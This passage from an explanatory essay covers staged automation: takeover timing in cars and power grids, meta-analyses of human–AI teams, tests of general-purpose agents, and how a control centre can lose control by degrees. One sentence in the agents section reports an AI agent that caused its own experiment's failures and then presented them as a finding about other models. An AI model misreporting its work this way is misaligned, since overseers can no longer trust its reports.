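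Supporters of level 3 can argue that it brings some of the benefits of automation before cars can handle every situation, and that a slow car in a traffic jam can stop fairly safely if the driver fails to react. Opponents answer that a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the road, and that a more reliable car makes the driver less ready for the rare request to take over. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 333 metres at 120 km/h.

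Both companies accepted partial automation, limiting their systems to certain conditions, but they disagreed about what should happen when a car reaches those limits. For other workflows, this favours giving the operator whole cases from the start, when possible, rather than handing them a case halfway through. It also favours having a safe automatic response for when nobody takes over.

The available time matters more than the type of work. Mussi and colleagues describe a useful measure from power grids, the *last time to decide*, which is the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 4 minutes to work. The last time to decide is 11 minutes from now. If the operator needs 6 minutes to understand the situation and choose a remedy, the system has to defer within the next 5 minutes.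 If it can't do so reliably, the premise about the operator fails, even if the operator is skilled.

### Advice without automation

An organisation could avoid takeovers by having the system advise on every case while the operator makes all the decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with arrangements of this kind. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large difference. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

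When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This somewhat supports dividing the work. The system would handle the simple cases, where it is better, and might advise the operator on hard ones, where the operator is better.

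However, there is little direct evidence for such a division. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combinations in these experiments performed 0.22 standard deviations better than the stronger partner alone, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be worse performance.

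Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. On average, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner in the ten studies with feedback and slightly worse in the others, but the evidence for a difference was tentative.

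Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When the AI gave explanations without feedback, the combined results were clearly worse than those of the stronger partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, the average difference was positive but uncertain. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this pattern.

The reply matters for staged introduction because operators use a system for years. T-Tech's operators may find out quickly whether an answer satisfied a customer, but controllers seldom get such clear feedback on a single instruction.

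Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. This time, dividing the labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. This finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

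Combining human and AI judgements can work well if people form theirs independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and models made different errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found in seven clinical datasets that a combination is more accurate than both the human and the AI only if each can correct the other's mistakes. This is harder when the AI is already very accurate. An organisation might therefore use independent judgements for a few important cases, but having an operator judge every case separately would save no labour.

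In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose advice works as well as it did with hotel reviews, where it closed 14 points of an 18-point gap. The operator would then make about 1.9 errors in the simple cases instead of 3.5. If advice made no difference in the hard cases, the total would be 8.4 errors, compared with 7.9 under partial automation. This small advantage would disappear if partial automation raised the operator's error rate on hard cases by only 7 percent, from 2.17 to 2.32 percent. On safety alone, advice is therefore close to partial automation. But it saves much less of the operator's time, and a tired operator may start accepting the advice without thinking about it.

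### Waiting for full automation

Another option is to keep the work manual until a system can do all of it. This avoids missed deferrals, takeovers and interactions between automated and manual cases. If partial automation would have worked as planned, waiting two years leads to about 50 more errors, at 2.1 a month. If the smaller problems in the table would have occurred together, waiting prevents about 11 errors over the same period.

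A careful organisation that waits would still begin with a limited release, but it could make this stage shorter and would have less reason to let operators' skills fade in the meantime.

For some tasks, waiting or advice is not realistic. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow to take part. They would allow full automation there, with built-in safety limits and fallbacks, but would require a person's approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure.

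### Do general-purpose agents make decomposition unnecessary?

The Reykjavik method assumes that a system has to learn a job piece by piece. A general-purpose agent can already use software, read procedures and write messages when a company deploys it, so the company might give it the whole job at once.

Recent progress gives this objection some force. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as graphic design and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7 percent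 and took about 75 minutes.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the newer Fable 5.2 as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This complicates staged introduction. Developers can keep a system out of a measurable condition such as rain, but they can't restrict its use in the same way to avoid a weakness they can't describe.

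In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested such agents by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models, which is a bad sign for designs that rely on an agent to notice its own mistakes.

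Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These tests don't rule out giving an agent a whole operational job. Epoch's tasks are few and often open-ended, while Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, which makes up much of customer support. But Epoch, where a person can reject a bad chart, counts a task as automated when the result is usually acceptable, and that standard is too low for a control centre.

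Epoch has ended up introducing AI into its own work more or less in stages. It removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. It now partly automates that step in its daily work, while people still do the rest.

General-purpose agents therefore weaken the case for decomposition as a way of teaching, since a company may no longer need to train a system on one decision at a time or plan a curriculum. The company still has to choose which actions the agent may take, in which situations, and who checks them. It can use the list of decisions to work out what to test and which permissions to grant, provided the software lets people switch off each permission separately.

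### Automation that nobody decided on

A series of small, reasonable steps can lead to an arrangement that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose ten controllers handle 1,000 arrivals a month, 100 each. The system's coverage grows from 70 to 85 and then 95 percent, and at each step reviewers find that total errors have fallen. The centre doesn't replace controllers who retire, so eventually four remain, sharing the 50 arrivals a month that the system doesn't handle.

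If the system then develops a fault, each controller has to handle 250 arrivals a month, two and a half times as many as before, with far less recent practice. The centre can still switch the system off, but can no longer do the work without it. At each review, the reviewers assumed that the centre could stop using automation if necessary, but they did not check whether the latest step had made this harder.

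In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, enough capacity to deal with obstacles. They argue that people can lose control by degrees, even when the AI involved is far below superintelligence and doesn't gain control itself. In this sense, the centre with four controllers has lost some control, even though its system has only landed aircraft.

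Chin and colleagues also discuss a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that such incremental changes could weaken people's influence over economies, cultures and states. A control centre is a much simpler case, because one organisation can still count its staff and reverse its decisions.

A defender of gradual steps could reply that an unplanned result isn't necessarily bad. If every review was right, the centre makes fewer errors than it did at the start, and it would have made more without the later steps. This reply is strong as long as the system keeps working, but it fails if the reviews counted only errors in normal operation and left out the harm from a long failure.

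The centre can guard against this by setting a maximum coverage and a minimum number of trained controllers before the first step, and by comparing each new step with both the original manual operation and the previous step. It could also periodically have its controllers handle a full day's traffic in a simulator, with the system switched off and no more staff than the centre actually has.
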